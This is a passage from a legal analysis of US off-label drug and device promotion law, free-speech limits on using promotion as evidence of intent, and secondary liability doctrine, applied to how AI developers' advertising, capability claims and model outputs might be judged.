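A whistleblower's complaint, reported in CBS News' *Pfizer's West Side Story*, alleged that sales representatives gave doctors reprints of articles about off-label uses. Representatives had instructions to fold over the first page, which listed what the FDA had and had not approved Bextra for, so that it became the last. One manager also awarded points for protocols, with 5,000 points worth about $50. Even a reward that small is evidence of what the manager wanted staff to do.

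A company's choice of customers can also be evidence of off-label promotion. According to Life Extension Magazine, the FDA had approved Bextra only for arthritis and menstrual cramps, yet sales managers targeted anaesthesiologists and oral surgeons as well as orthopaedic and foot surgeons. The magazine belongs to a vendor of health products and is a weaker source than a court document. If its account is right, targeting anaesthesiologists is stronger evidence than targeting orthopaedic surgeons, who see many patients with arthritis, because anaesthesiologists would have little use for the drug except around an operation.

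In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion, then the largest health care fraud settlement in US history. The Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* describes how the company promoted the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, for whom the FDA had never approved it. Prosecutors alleged that the company helped to prepare and distribute a journal article falsely claiming that a trial had shown the drug worked in young patients. They also alleged that it withheld two other studies that had failed to show this, and paid speakers to address doctors at dinners and spa events. For another antidepressant, Wellbutrin, prosecutors cited paid speakers, sham advisory boards and supposedly independent courses that promoted it for weight loss and sexual dysfunction.

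The settlement also required GlaxoSmithKline to stop basing its sales force's pay on sales goals for each territory, a practice the Department of Justice called one of the driving forces behind the conduct. Sales goals don't have to mention off-label uses, so they are weak evidence of off-label promotion, but they help explain why sales staff would promote any use that increased prescriptions. About $1.8 billion of the $3 billion settlement related to off-label promotion and kickbacks for doctors. The rest concerned false price reports, as well as missing safety data and misleading claims about a diabetes drug.

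### What the settlements left undecided

All three companies settled, so no jury weighed this evidence and no appeals court decided whether it was enough. The guilty pleas are admissions, but they cover only part of the conduct. GlaxoSmithKline, for example, agreed to plead guilty to three counts, and the Department of Justice described the remaining claims as "allegations only", with no determination of liability.

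Prosecutors had their own reasons to avoid a trial. Life Extension Magazine quotes Mike Loucks, one of the federal prosecutors in the Pfizer case, as saying that prosecuting the company would hurt many employees who had done nothing wrong. The subsidiary pleaded guilty instead. The settlements therefore show what investigators look for, but they set little precedent on what a court requires. It is also unclear how well they deterred companies. Loucks complained in 2009 that Pfizer had been breaking the law on its own products while negotiating the Warner-Lambert settlement with his office.

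### A sinus device with the wrong holes

*United States v. Facteau* went to trial and tested whether a product's design and a company's internal documents could outweigh the label. The device closely resembled the spacer in the FDA's hypothetical example.

Acclarent made devices for ear, nose and throat surgeons. Its main treatment for blocked sinuses did not work in the ethmoid sinuses, a group of small cavities between the eyes. In January 2006 chief executive William Facteau and other officers approved a project to develop a device for those sinuses. The written specification required it to deliver Kenalog-40, a steroid, for 14 days. The result was the Relieva Stratus Microflow Spacer, a small balloon with many tiny pores, which a surgeon would place in the sinus and fill through a thin tube. Acclarent matched the pores to the thickness of Kenalog so that the drug would seep out over about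 two weeks.

The company then asked the FDA to clear the device for a different purpose, as a spacer that would hold the sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. It planned to seek clearance for the steroid later. This approach let Acclarent use a faster route, open to devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared Stratus in September 2006.

Acclarent's scientific advisers understood that Stratus was badly suited to the use on its label. Saline is much thinner than Kenalog and would run out of the pores, and the balloon held too little of it to do much good. The FDA's clearance was consistent with their view, because at that stage the agency could consider only the uses on the proposed label, the limit behind Shapiro's objection. A drawback of that limit is that a company can obtain clearance with a label that does not fit its product,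 as Acclarent did.

In April 2007 Acclarent asked to change the instructions so that surgeons could fill the balloon with saline or some "other therapeutic agent". The FDA refused and told the company it would need a new clearance before marketing the device for that use. In September a committee still approved a plan to market Stratus for delivering Kenalog. Facteau and Patrick Fabian, the vice president of sales, attended. The committee knew the company lacked clearance and hoped to apply for it early in 2008. But the necessary clinical research stopped twice, first because the FDA found a significant risk to the participants and later after reports of adverse events. Acclarent never submitted the application but launched the device in 2008.

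At a conference that July, two surgeons demonstrated Stratus with Kenalog on a live video feed. One of them, an adviser to the company, showed saline running straight out of the balloon. Acclarent gave its sales representatives a video and printed sheets that showed the balloon apparently full of Kenalog. When it trained surgeons, they usually practised with the steroid or with coffee creamer, which looks like it. A sales guide described Kenalog as the only agent that worked "optimally" with the device and included "probing questions" that would lead surgeons to ask about steroids themselves.

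Acclarent's trainers did tell surgeons that the FDA had cleared Stratus only for use with saline. At a trade fair in September, the staff selling to US customers avoided discussing off-label uses, as the company's regulatory officers had directed. But they sent anyone who asked what the device was for to the international side of the same booth, where colleagues told them about Kenalog. A surgeon who advised the company testified that he used saline in about 15 per cent of his procedures with the device.

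These precautions carried little weight because hardly anyone at Acclarent tried to sell the permitted use. The sales representatives who testified had never received marketing material about the benefits of saline. According to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Upholds Acclarent Executives Strict Liability Conviction for Off-Label Promotion* (2020), they had also never marketed the device for saline and had trained doctors to use it only with Kenalog. The device was almost useless for its official purpose, yet sales reached $33.5 million by 2011.

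Prosecutors would rarely find such a clear mismatch in a general-purpose AI model, because it performs its permitted tasks well and developers openly advertise it for them. Prosecutors would have to rely more on internal plans and on features that only make sense for a forbidden use.

### What the jury decided

After a thirty-day trial in 2016, the jury convicted both executives on ten counts of distributing adulterated or misbranded devices but acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud. It also found that they had not intended to defraud or mislead, so the convictions were misdemeanours. Prosecutors had argued that Stratus was misbranded because its labelling was false or misleading, because it lacked adequate directions, and because Acclarent had no clearance for the real use. The jury accepted only the argument about clearance.

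The verdict is consistent because intended use and intent to deceive are different. The jurors could conclude that the executives meant surgeons to fill the device with a steroid without concluding that they meant to trick anyone, since the surgeons knew what they were buying. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief urging reversal, says in *United States v. Facteau* (2023) that the jury found that neither defendant made false or misleading statements. According to Lipez, the jury found only that the government had not proved its theory of false or misleading labelling.

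The trial judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000, although the record showed no injury to patients. On appeal, Fabian argued that only statements to customers could establish a device's intended use. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. Lipez, writing for the court, reasoned that a company's internal documents are outward evidence of its intent, just as an advertisement is. The court also rejected the executives' free-speech defence.

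Fabian also wanted the government to produce promotional statements for each of the ten shipments in the case. The court held that evidence about the whole enterprise was enough, since the company had aimed from the start to sell Stratus for Kenalog. Prosecutors also did not have to show that Fabian took part in the company's FDA filings, because he had marketed the device and, as head of sales, had the authority to prevent or correct the violation.

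These rulings made more law than the three corporate settlements. FDLI's *U.S. v. Facteau* treats the number of outside briefs as a sign of the appeal's importance, and both Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline joined one of them. But Lipez expressly left open whether the government must produce at least some promotional material to prove an intended use, as two other courts had suggested. He did not need to decide this because Acclarent had promoted the steroid extensively. The case therefore does not establish that design and internal plans would be enough against a company that said nothing publicly about the use.

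### Separating information from promotion

A ban on promotion can also keep useful information from doctors, because the manufacturer often knows most about its product. In January 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on when a company may send doctors unsolicited scientific information about unapproved uses. If the company follows the recommendations, the agency does not intend to treat the communication, "standing alone", as evidence of a new intended use. The communication and the company's knowledge that doctors use the product off-label are not enough together to show intent either. The FDA can still rely on other evidence, such as a design like Acclarent's.

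The safe harbour applies when a company communicates with professionals who treat individual patients and the product is already lawful for at least one use. The company must base its message on a published source, such as a journal article, a clinical guideline or a textbook. The FDA trusts independent publishers more because their business does not depend on selling the product. Companies may add their own presentations of the material, but these must meet further conditions.

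Under the guidance, the difference between information and promotion depends mainly on whether the doctor can evaluate the evidence. The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must not distort them or keep circulating findings that later research has refuted. It must disclose that the FDA has not approved the use, along with the relevant serious risks, any sound studies that reached a conflicting conclusion, and its financial ties to the authors. GlaxoSmithKline's alleged article about Paxil would fail these standards because it misreported the trial. An accurate article about Bextra might have passed, but not with the page listing the approved uses folded out of sight.

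A company must also keep this information apart from its advertising. The FDA recommends separate emails and web pages, with no direct link from a promotional page to one about unapproved uses. It strongly recommends dividing the booth at conferences. Acclarent had divided its booth but used the international side to pitch the steroid to US surgeons, so a partition proves little without evidence of what staff on each side said. McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products* lists celebrity endorsements, emotional appeals, gifts and jingles among the persuasive techniques that fall outside the safe harbour.

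King & Spalding's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses (SIUU)* (2025) describes the final version as giving companies more room than the 2023 draft. Companies cannot yet rely on it fully, because the FDA marked the document "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office rules on its information-collection requirements. The agency's website still carried that notice in March 2026. Even once the guidance takes effect, it will not bind the FDA.

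## Does free speech stop a regulator from using promotion as evidence of intent?

Much of the evidence against Acclarent's executives was what the company's staff had told surgeons. Manufacturers argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, prevents the government from using such statements to prove a crime, at least when they are true.

### The manufacturers' argument

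The manufacturers argue that the Constitution protects truthful advertising as speech. The use they promote is lawful, because doctors may prescribe off-label. Selling the approved product is also lawful, as long as the manufacturer doesn't intend the unapproved use. They conclude that if the only evidence of that intent is a true statement about a lawful use, the government is really punishing the manufacturer for making the statement.

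The premises don't hold for every seller. False or misleading advertising isn't protected, and a company whose drug has no approval, like the peptide sellers, can't argue that the sale was lawful to begin with. For truthful promotion of approved products, the dispute is about the conclusion. A statement can determine whether a sale is legal without itself being what the law prohibits.

### The test for commercial speech

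In December 1973, during an energy crisis, New York's utility regulator ordered electricity companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. One company challenged the order, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (Powell, 1980). Courts still use the case's four-step test for restrictions on commercial speech, meaning speech that concerns only the economic interests of the speaker and the audience.

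A court first asks whether the speech is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. If so, the government may prohibit it. Otherwise, the government must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. This test is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny, which applies to most laws that restrict speech because of its content and requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

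### Three rulings that favoured manufacturers

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using records of individual doctors' prescriptions in marketing unless the doctor consented. Researchers and many others could use the records freely. The Court held that pharmaceutical marketing is protected expression and that Vermont had singled out both a type of message and a type of speaker. The law therefore faced "heightened" scrutiny, and it failed even the *Central Hudson* test. The Court did not decide how much stricter than *Central Hudson* the scrutiny should be. It also did not consider the use of speech as evidence, because Vermont had restricted the marketing itself.

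A year later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied *Sorrell* to off-label promotion in *United States v. Caronia*. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Orphan Medical, which made Xyrem, a powerful sedative approved for some patients with narcolepsy. In October 2005 he told a doctor that Xyrem could also treat insomnia, Parkinson's disease and several other conditions. A week later he introduced the doctor to a physician whom Orphan paid to promote such uses. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to put a misbranded drug on the market and acquitted him of the other charges.

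Two of the three appeal judges vacated the conviction. The government argued that it had used Caronia's statements only as evidence of Xyrem's intended use, but the majority rejected that claim based on the trial record. Prosecutors had mentioned his promotion more than forty times in their closing arguments and never told the jury that it was evidence of intent. The trial judge had also told jurors that company representatives "are not permitted to promote" unapproved uses.

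The majority decided that the government had prosecuted Caronia for his speech, then applied the *Central Hudson* test. It accepted that off-label use is lawful, that promoting it is not inherently misleading, and that the government has a substantial interest in drug safety and in its approval process. But the majority thought that banning manufacturers' promotion would do little for those interests, since doctors could still prescribe off-label and anyone else could still recommend it. Keeping true information from doctors might also lead to worse treatment. The ban was also more extensive than necessary, because the government could require disclaimers, cap off-label prescriptions or prohibit especially worrying uses.

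The FDA considered these alternatives in a 2017 memorandum, which it summarises in the Federal Register. It concluded that none of them served all the purposes of reviewing products before sale, which include giving companies a reason to run reliable trials. This is a serious answer to the majority's reasoning on necessity, because a doctor who reads a disclaimer learns that a use is unapproved but still has no reliable trial to consult.

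*Caronia* is narrower than its language on free speech suggests. The majority read the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as not prohibiting truthful off-label promotion by itself, but did not strike down any part of the Act. It limited that reading to approved drugs whose off-label use is legal, and it assumed without deciding that prosecutors could use promotion as evidence of intended use. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction on First Amendment Grounds* notes that the ruling applies only within the Second Circuit and does not address felony misbranding.

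The third case, *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), tested how far a regulator could still use promotion as evidence of intent after *Caronia*. It concerned Vascepa, a heart drug that was later at issue in the patent case *Hikma v. Amarin*. Amarin had run a trial showing that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of blood fat, in patients outside its approved use. The FDA accepted the result but doubted that lower triglycerides would protect these patients' hearts, and refused to approve the use. It also warned that Vascepa might be misbranded if Amarin marketed it for these patients. Amarin sued for the right to tell doctors about the trial.

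The FDA argued that *Caronia* had depended on the jury instructions and closing arguments in one trial, and that the agency could still bring a case based only on truthful promotion. A federal trial judge in New York disagreed, declaring that Amarin could truthfully promote the use and that such speech "may not form the basis of a prosecution for misbranding" (Justia, *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration*).

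The judge distinguished a criminal act from the intent behind it. Truthful promotion could not be the act, but it could be evidence of why a company had done something else. At the hearing he gave the example of a manufacturer that gave doctors money or resort holidays for prescribing a drug off-label. Amarin's lawyer agreed that the manufacturer's truthful statements might then be admissible to show what the rewards were for.

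*Amarin* was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, about particular statements and the evidence available at the time. Its facts were also unusually favourable to the company, because the FDA had approved the design of the clinical trial and confirmed its result in writing. The judge could therefore assess whether most of the statements were true without a long dispute between experts. The FDA notes that in 2016 the Second Circuit itself said that *Caronia* had left open the use of promotion as evidence of intended use.

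### Speech as evidence of something else

The government's answer comes from *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), in which a man convicted of aggravated battery faced a longer sentence because he had a racial motive, which prosecutors proved with his own statements. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not prevent the government from using speech to prove motive, intent or another element of a crime. The Court did not weigh the state's interests against the speaker's, as *Central Hudson* would require, because it did not consider this use of speech a restriction on speech.

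Many ordinary laws depend on the same reasoning. The FDA gives the example of a glass pipe, which is illegal drug paraphernalia only if someone intends it for drug use. If a shopkeeper tells customers that his pipes are ideal for smoking crack, a prosecutor can quote the remark as evidence of intent, even if it is accurate.

In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied *Mitchell* to product labels. A seller of saw palmetto extract wanted to put a medical claim on the label without FDA approval. The court reasoned that the claim was evidence of how the seller wanted customers to use the extract. That intended use made the extract a drug, which was illegal to sell without approval. The same court reaffirmed this approach in *Nicopure Labs v. FDA* (2019), a challenge to the rules on e-cigarettes. It added that reviewing products before sale requires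 companies to substantiate their claims but does not ban accurate ones.

The First Circuit followed these cases in *Facteau*. The defendants wanted the trial judge to tell jurors that truthful statements could not create a new intended use. She instead told them they could consider truthful promotion as evidence but could not convict on it alone. On appeal, Facteau argued that this let the government punish protected speech through a "backdoor". The court replied that *Mitchell* allowed the evidence and that the facts differed from those in *Caronia*. Prosecutors in *Facteau* had relied on the device's design and internal plans as well as promotion. Caronia's whole job was to promote a drug, whereas Facteau and Fabian had made business decisions, including about regulatory and sales strategy. Their convictions also rested on the device's missing clearance, which depended less on what anyone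 had said than the inadequate-directions charge in *Caronia* did.

Facteau also attacked the FDA's safe harbours for scientific information. He argued that by promising not to use some statements as evidence, the agency burdened the rest because of their content. He had not raised this at trial, so the court looked only for an obvious error and found none. Lipez thought the safe harbours reduced the speech the government could use and reflected common sense, since a company that answers a doctor's unprompted question reveals less about its aims than one that raises the subject itself.

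Lipez accepted that companies would choose their words more carefully if prosecutors could quote them, but treated this as a side effect of regulating what they sell. Companies, however, worry that the FDA's approach discourages truthful communication, according to Ropes & Gray's *A Question of Intent* (2021), which also notes that the agency refused to write the safe harbours in its guidance into the regulations. Because the guidance is not binding, a cautious company has a reason to say less than the law permits.

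### When promotion is the only evidence

It is easy to distinguish punishing speech from using it as evidence when a company has designed a device for the forbidden use or paid doctors to adopt that use. It is harder when the company has only sold an approved drug and truthfully described another use for it.

Judge Livingston, dissenting in *Caronia 2d Circuit Slip Opinion* (2012), thought the distinction survived even then. She reasoned that speech alone was never enough to convict Caronia, because a jury that doubted whether he and Orphan meant to sell Xyrem at all would have had to acquit him. The majority claimed to leave open whether promotion could be used to prove this offence, but she could not see how its reasoning would ever allow that.

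Livingston compared the case to employment discrimination. An employer may refuse to promote someone for her attitude but not for her sex, and the employer's own remarks can prove the reason. She also cited the film *Arsenic and Old Lace*, in which two sisters serve poisoned wine to lonely old men. Even if drinking arsenic were legal, she argued, the sisters would have no right to keep their truthful statements of intent out of court.

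The employment example is the better comparison, but it is not exact. An employer who passes over a woman because of her sex breaks the law even if he never mentions his reason, so a remark revealing it is only evidence of an offence that already exists. But if a drug company silently hopes for off-label sales, there may be nothing to prosecute without promotion, payments or a design that reveals its intent, because the FDA does not treat knowledge of those sales as enough. Promotion then comes close to creating the offence. Livingston herself recognised that a ban worded in terms of intent can still raise a constitutional problem, as a law against sending leaflets with the intent to influence someone's vote would.

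*Facteau* did not settle the question, because the jury had plenty of other evidence and the judge had told it not to convict on truthful promotion alone. According to Ropes & Gray, the judge relied on *Caronia* and *Amarin* to distinguish truthful speech alone from speech connected with other conduct. McConnell, a former federal prosecutor, considers her opinion "at war with itself". He objects that she allowed truthful promotion as evidence of intent even though the jury convicted only on counts that did not depend on intent. But those counts still required proof of the device's intended use, though not of an intent to deceive. McConnell makes a better point when he asks whether the defendants ever denied wanting off-label sales. If they did not, the government had less need to use the promotion as evidence.

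A company is in a weaker position if its product has no approval for any medical use. In *Whitaker*, saw palmetto extract was legal to sell as long as it was not a drug, and only the proposed claim would have made it one, so Livingston thought the case could not be distinguished from *Caronia*. Other courts have relied on the missing approval. In *United States v. Caputo* (2008), the Seventh Circuit upheld convictions over an uncleared steriliser and reasoned that there was "no lawful activity for speech to promote". A prosecutor can thus often rely on promotion alone if the product is unapproved, but if it is approved, it is safer to find evidence of conduct other than speech.

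### Later Supreme Court rulings

One commenter on the draft of the FDA's 2021 rule argued that newer Supreme Court decisions had effectively overruled *Central Hudson* and *Mitchell*, so that every restriction based on the content of commercial speech now faced strict scrutiny. The FDA replied that the Court had overruled neither. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), a trademark case, only one justice had proposed replacing *Central Hudson* with strict scrutiny, and several appeals courts had continued to apply *Central Hudson* after *Sorrell*.

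Two more recent rulings are relevant but don't settle the question. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to protected speech only incidentally. The ruling helps regulators argue that a law with a legitimate target does not become a speech restriction just because it makes some speech less convenient.

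*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) is more useful to manufacturers. Colorado had banned therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and defended the ban as a regulation of professional conduct. The Court held that the law, as applied to a counsellor who only talked with her clients, regulated speech based on viewpoint. A manufacturer could cite the case against a regulator that labels pure promotion as conduct. But Colorado prohibited the counsellor's conversations themselves, whereas drug law prohibits a sale, and regulators use what the seller said as evidence of the sale's purpose. *Chiles* therefore helps manufacturers most in cases like *Caronia*, where prosecutors have little evidence besides the promotion.

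### Promotion of AI models

An AI developer's advertisements are commercial speech, much as a drug company's are. Published capability results are harder to classify, because a technical report can be both a scientific document and a sales tool. The FDA accepts that scientific speech sometimes deserves the highest protection, but it points to a 1998 trial-court decision that treated such speech as commercial when a company distributed it to increase sales. By that reasoning, a benchmark table in a research paper might receive more protection than the same table in a sales presentation.

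The classification matters less if a regulator uses the table only as evidence. The statements in *Mitchell* were not commercial speech, and the Court still allowed prosecutors to use them. But the regulator needs a valid law that makes the developer's intention relevant. Drug law, for example, prohibits selling a product without approval for its intended use. If no comparable law covers a model, proof that its developer intended a certain use may have no legal effect under this theory.

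Such a law would be more likely to survive a free speech challenge if it regulated the sale of models rather than their advertising. If a state banned developers from advertising that their models can find security flaws in software, it would be restricting speech directly. A court would probably strike down the ban, because owners may lawfully test their own systems and the state could require identity checks instead. But if the state required a licence to sell models intended for breaking into other people's systems, it would be regulating the sale, and prosecutors could quote a developer's advertisements as evidence that an unlicensed model was intended for that use.

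The advertisement itself loses protection if it promotes a crime. An advertisement offering a model for stealing from bank accounts would fail the first step of *Central Hudson*, even if it described the results accurately. But acceptable-use policies also forbid some legal uses, and a truthful advertisement for one of those could keep its protection even though it undermined the disclaimer.

Most claims about dangerous capabilities describe something with both lawful and unlawful uses. "Finds flaws that human experts miss" would appeal to a bank's security team as well as to a burglar. If the claim is true, the developer has a good argument that it is protected speech, and by itself it is weak evidence of which customer the developer had in mind. It would be far stronger evidence if it appeared on a forum where criminals trade stolen passwords, or if sales staff followed it with advice on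 getting around the model's permission checks.

Developers also publish capability results as warnings. When a company sends doctors extra safety information to reduce the risks of an unapproved use, the FDA does not consider that relevant to intended use. By analogy, a developer's warning in a safety report that its model could help someone make a pathogen should not count as evidence that the developer wants customers to make one. Otherwise developers would have a reason to stop publishing the results that outsiders most need. This protection would not cover false assurances. If a developer advertised that its filters blocked such requests when its own tests showed that they often failed, the claim would be misleading and the First Amendment would not protect it.

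### The model's own outputs

A model's answers raise a separate issue because no person wrote them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

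Her ruling leaves room for a better argument, because it does not hold that outputs can never be speech and, as an early-stage trial-court decision, does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed the ruling. Justice Barrett had raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. She questioned whether a platform's decisions to remove posts would still be expressive if its owners left those decisions to an AI system.

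Whether a model's outputs are speech matters much less for proving intended use than it does when a law prohibits certain answers, or when someone sues over what a chatbot told them. A regulator could test whether a model readily gives instructions for a forbidden use and treat the results as evidence about its design, much like the size of the pores in Acclarent's balloon. The developer has no First Amendment objection if the outputs are not speech, and *Mitchell* allows the regulator to use them as evidence even if they are.

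Developers have a plausible case that at least some outputs are their own expression, since they write rules for how a model should respond and train it to follow them. But in a dispute about misuse, a developer that had claimed a model's answers as its own speech would find it harder to blame them entirely on the user.

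## When does US liability law treat a seller as encouraging a buyer's misuse?

A company sued in an American court over a customer's misuse of its product can often avoid liability by blaming the customer, if the product also has lawful uses. Under the rules of secondary liability, a company is liable for a customer's wrong mainly when it took part in the wrong or encouraged it. The form of secondary liability that matters most for a seller's promotion is inducement, which means actively encouraging another person to break the law. The Supreme Court laid the foundations for these rules in two copyright cases. Since 2023, it has ruled for the company in four more disputes about other people's misuse, each time without a dissent.

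### From the video recorder to file sharing

In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, a home video recorder. Universal and Disney sued because customers were taping their programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The majority took this rule from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods that have lawful uses as well as infringing ones. Betamax owners mostly recorded programmes to watch later, which the majority considered lawful. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of three, each a generation apart, on copyright and disruptive technology.

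A general-purpose AI model would pass this test easily. But *Sony* only prevents a plaintiff from inferring intent from the sale of a product that customers can misuse. The plaintiff may still use other evidence of intent.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies had evidence that Grokster and StreamCast had encouraged copyright infringement. The two companies gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and most of the files were copyrighted. An appeals court had ruled for the two companies under *Sony* because people could also use the software to share files lawfully. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that results, if "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement" show that purpose. In the opinion,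 reprinted in Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability and TPMs (Week 11)*, the Court added that it may be impossible to enforce copyright against every individual infringer, which would leave suing the distributor as the only practical alternative.

The Court singled out three kinds of evidence of intent:

- Both companies pursued customers who they knew wanted to infringe, namely former users of Napster, a notorious file-sharing service. StreamCast advertised its program on Napster users' screens. Grokster sent out a newsletter promoting its access to popular copyrighted works. Both helped users who asked how to find or play such material.
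- Neither company tried to develop filters or other tools to reduce infringement.
- Both earned their money from advertisements shown to users, so their income grew as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

Of these, the Court gave the most weight to the pursuit of Napster's users. It counted StreamCast's internal messages and advertising designs aimed at those users as evidence, whether or not anyone outside the company had seen them. It said that the missing filters could not establish liability on their own if the product had substantial lawful uses, and that the business model was not enough on its own either.

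### Knowledge without participation

Two of the recent cases concerned aiding and abetting, which means deliberately helping someone else commit a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money but failed to remove its accounts and content. The Supreme Court held that these allegations were not enough to make the companies liable for the attack.

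Justice Kagan summarised the reasoning two years later in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). The companies' relationship with ISIS supporters, like their relationship with more than a billion other users, was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". They had neither encouraged ISIS nor given it special treatment.

In the case before Kagan, Mexico's government sued seven American gun manufacturers over drug cartel violence. A federal law bars most suits against gun manufacturers for crimes committed with their guns, with an exception for manufacturers that themselves knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing firearms. To fit the exception, Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. The Court held that the complaint did not plausibly allege this, so the federal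 law barred the suit. Mexico had shown only that the manufacturers knew some unidentified dealers broke the law, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers.

Mexico also cited the guns' design and marketing. Colt sold a pistol called "El Jefe" and another with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, and manufacturers had increased production of military-style rifles, which the cartels liked. Kagan replied that many ordinary customers bought the rifles too, and that the pistols might appeal to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans". A feature that attracts criminals is therefore weak evidence of assistance if it also attracts lawful buyers, as most features of a general-purpose AI model do.

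Kagan contrasted both cases with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had actively stimulated his purchases.

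Suppose the man who buys six boxes of cream chargers every Friday lives in a state where inhaling the gas is a crime. The kitchen shop's owner would not become his accomplice just by selling to him on the same terms as everyone else. If she knew what he did with the gas and offered him a discount for buying twelve boxes, she would be much closer to the pharmacy's position. So would an AI company whose sales staff learned that a customer was running scams and then helped the customer run them faster.

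The Court also distinguished acts from omissions. A failure to prevent misuse will rarely count as aiding and abetting unless the company had an "independent duty to act". Weak safeguards alone are therefore unlikely to make an AI developer an accomplice, but a statute that required better safeguards could change that.

### Cox and the billion-dollar verdict

The record companies that sued the internet provider Cox Communications could show much more specific knowledge on the defendant's part than Mexico could. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*, they argued that Cox had ignored more than 163,000 notices about subscribers downloading songs illegally. They also had evidence that a compliance manager had told his team to "F the DMCA", referring to the main US law on online copyright. A jury awarded them $1 billion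 in 2019. An appeals court later ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement.

On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that finding in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. It held that a company whose customers infringe copyright through its service shares the liability only if it meant them to use the service that way. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it (full holding on FindLaw). A provider induces infringement if it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", and a service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

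Cox had policies against infringement and sent warnings to subscribers. The manager's remark suggests that at least one person responsible for those policies had little respect for them. But under the Court's test, enforcing a ban badly is not the same as encouraging customers to break it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a rarely enforced acceptable-use policy.

The justices agreed on the result but not on how far to narrow secondary liability. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) says that the seven-justice majority seemingly rejected the older test, under which a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected that the majority had ruled out other common-law theories such as aiding and abetting, although she agreed that none would have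 succeeded against Cox (Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update*, 2026). Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* lists generative AI services among those the decision may affect.

### A generic drug with a skinny label

*Hikma v. Amarin* is the closest of these cases to a dispute about an acceptable-use policy, because Hikma's label left out the disputed use and Amarin, the plaintiff, relied heavily on Hikma's website and press releases. The drug was Vascepa, and Amarin had sued in 2015 for the right to promote it off-label.

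A drug company can patent a way of using a drug as well as the drug itself. When only some uses are still under patent, a generic manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve its copy for just the unpatented ones. The generic's label, known as a "skinny label", must leave out the patented uses but otherwise stay almost identical to the brand's. *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces this arrangement to the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which Congress passed to bring generics to market sooner.

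A skinny label doesn't stop doctors from prescribing the generic for the patented use. The generic and the brand-name drug are biologically equivalent, and every state permits or requires pharmacists to substitute the cheaper one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc.* (2026), Justice Jackson accepted that generic manufacturers "surely know (and perhaps even expect)" that this will happen.

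The FDA first approved Vascepa in 2012, for patients with very high triglyceride levels. In 2019 it approved a much more common use, reducing heart risk in certain patients who already take statins. A court invalidated Amarin's patents on the first use, but Amarin obtained new ones on the second. In 2020 the FDA approved Hikma's generic version with a skinny label that covered only the first use. Amarin sued soon after the generic went on sale.

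A claim that a company induced patent infringement has three elements:

- Another person, such as a prescribing doctor, directly infringes the patent.
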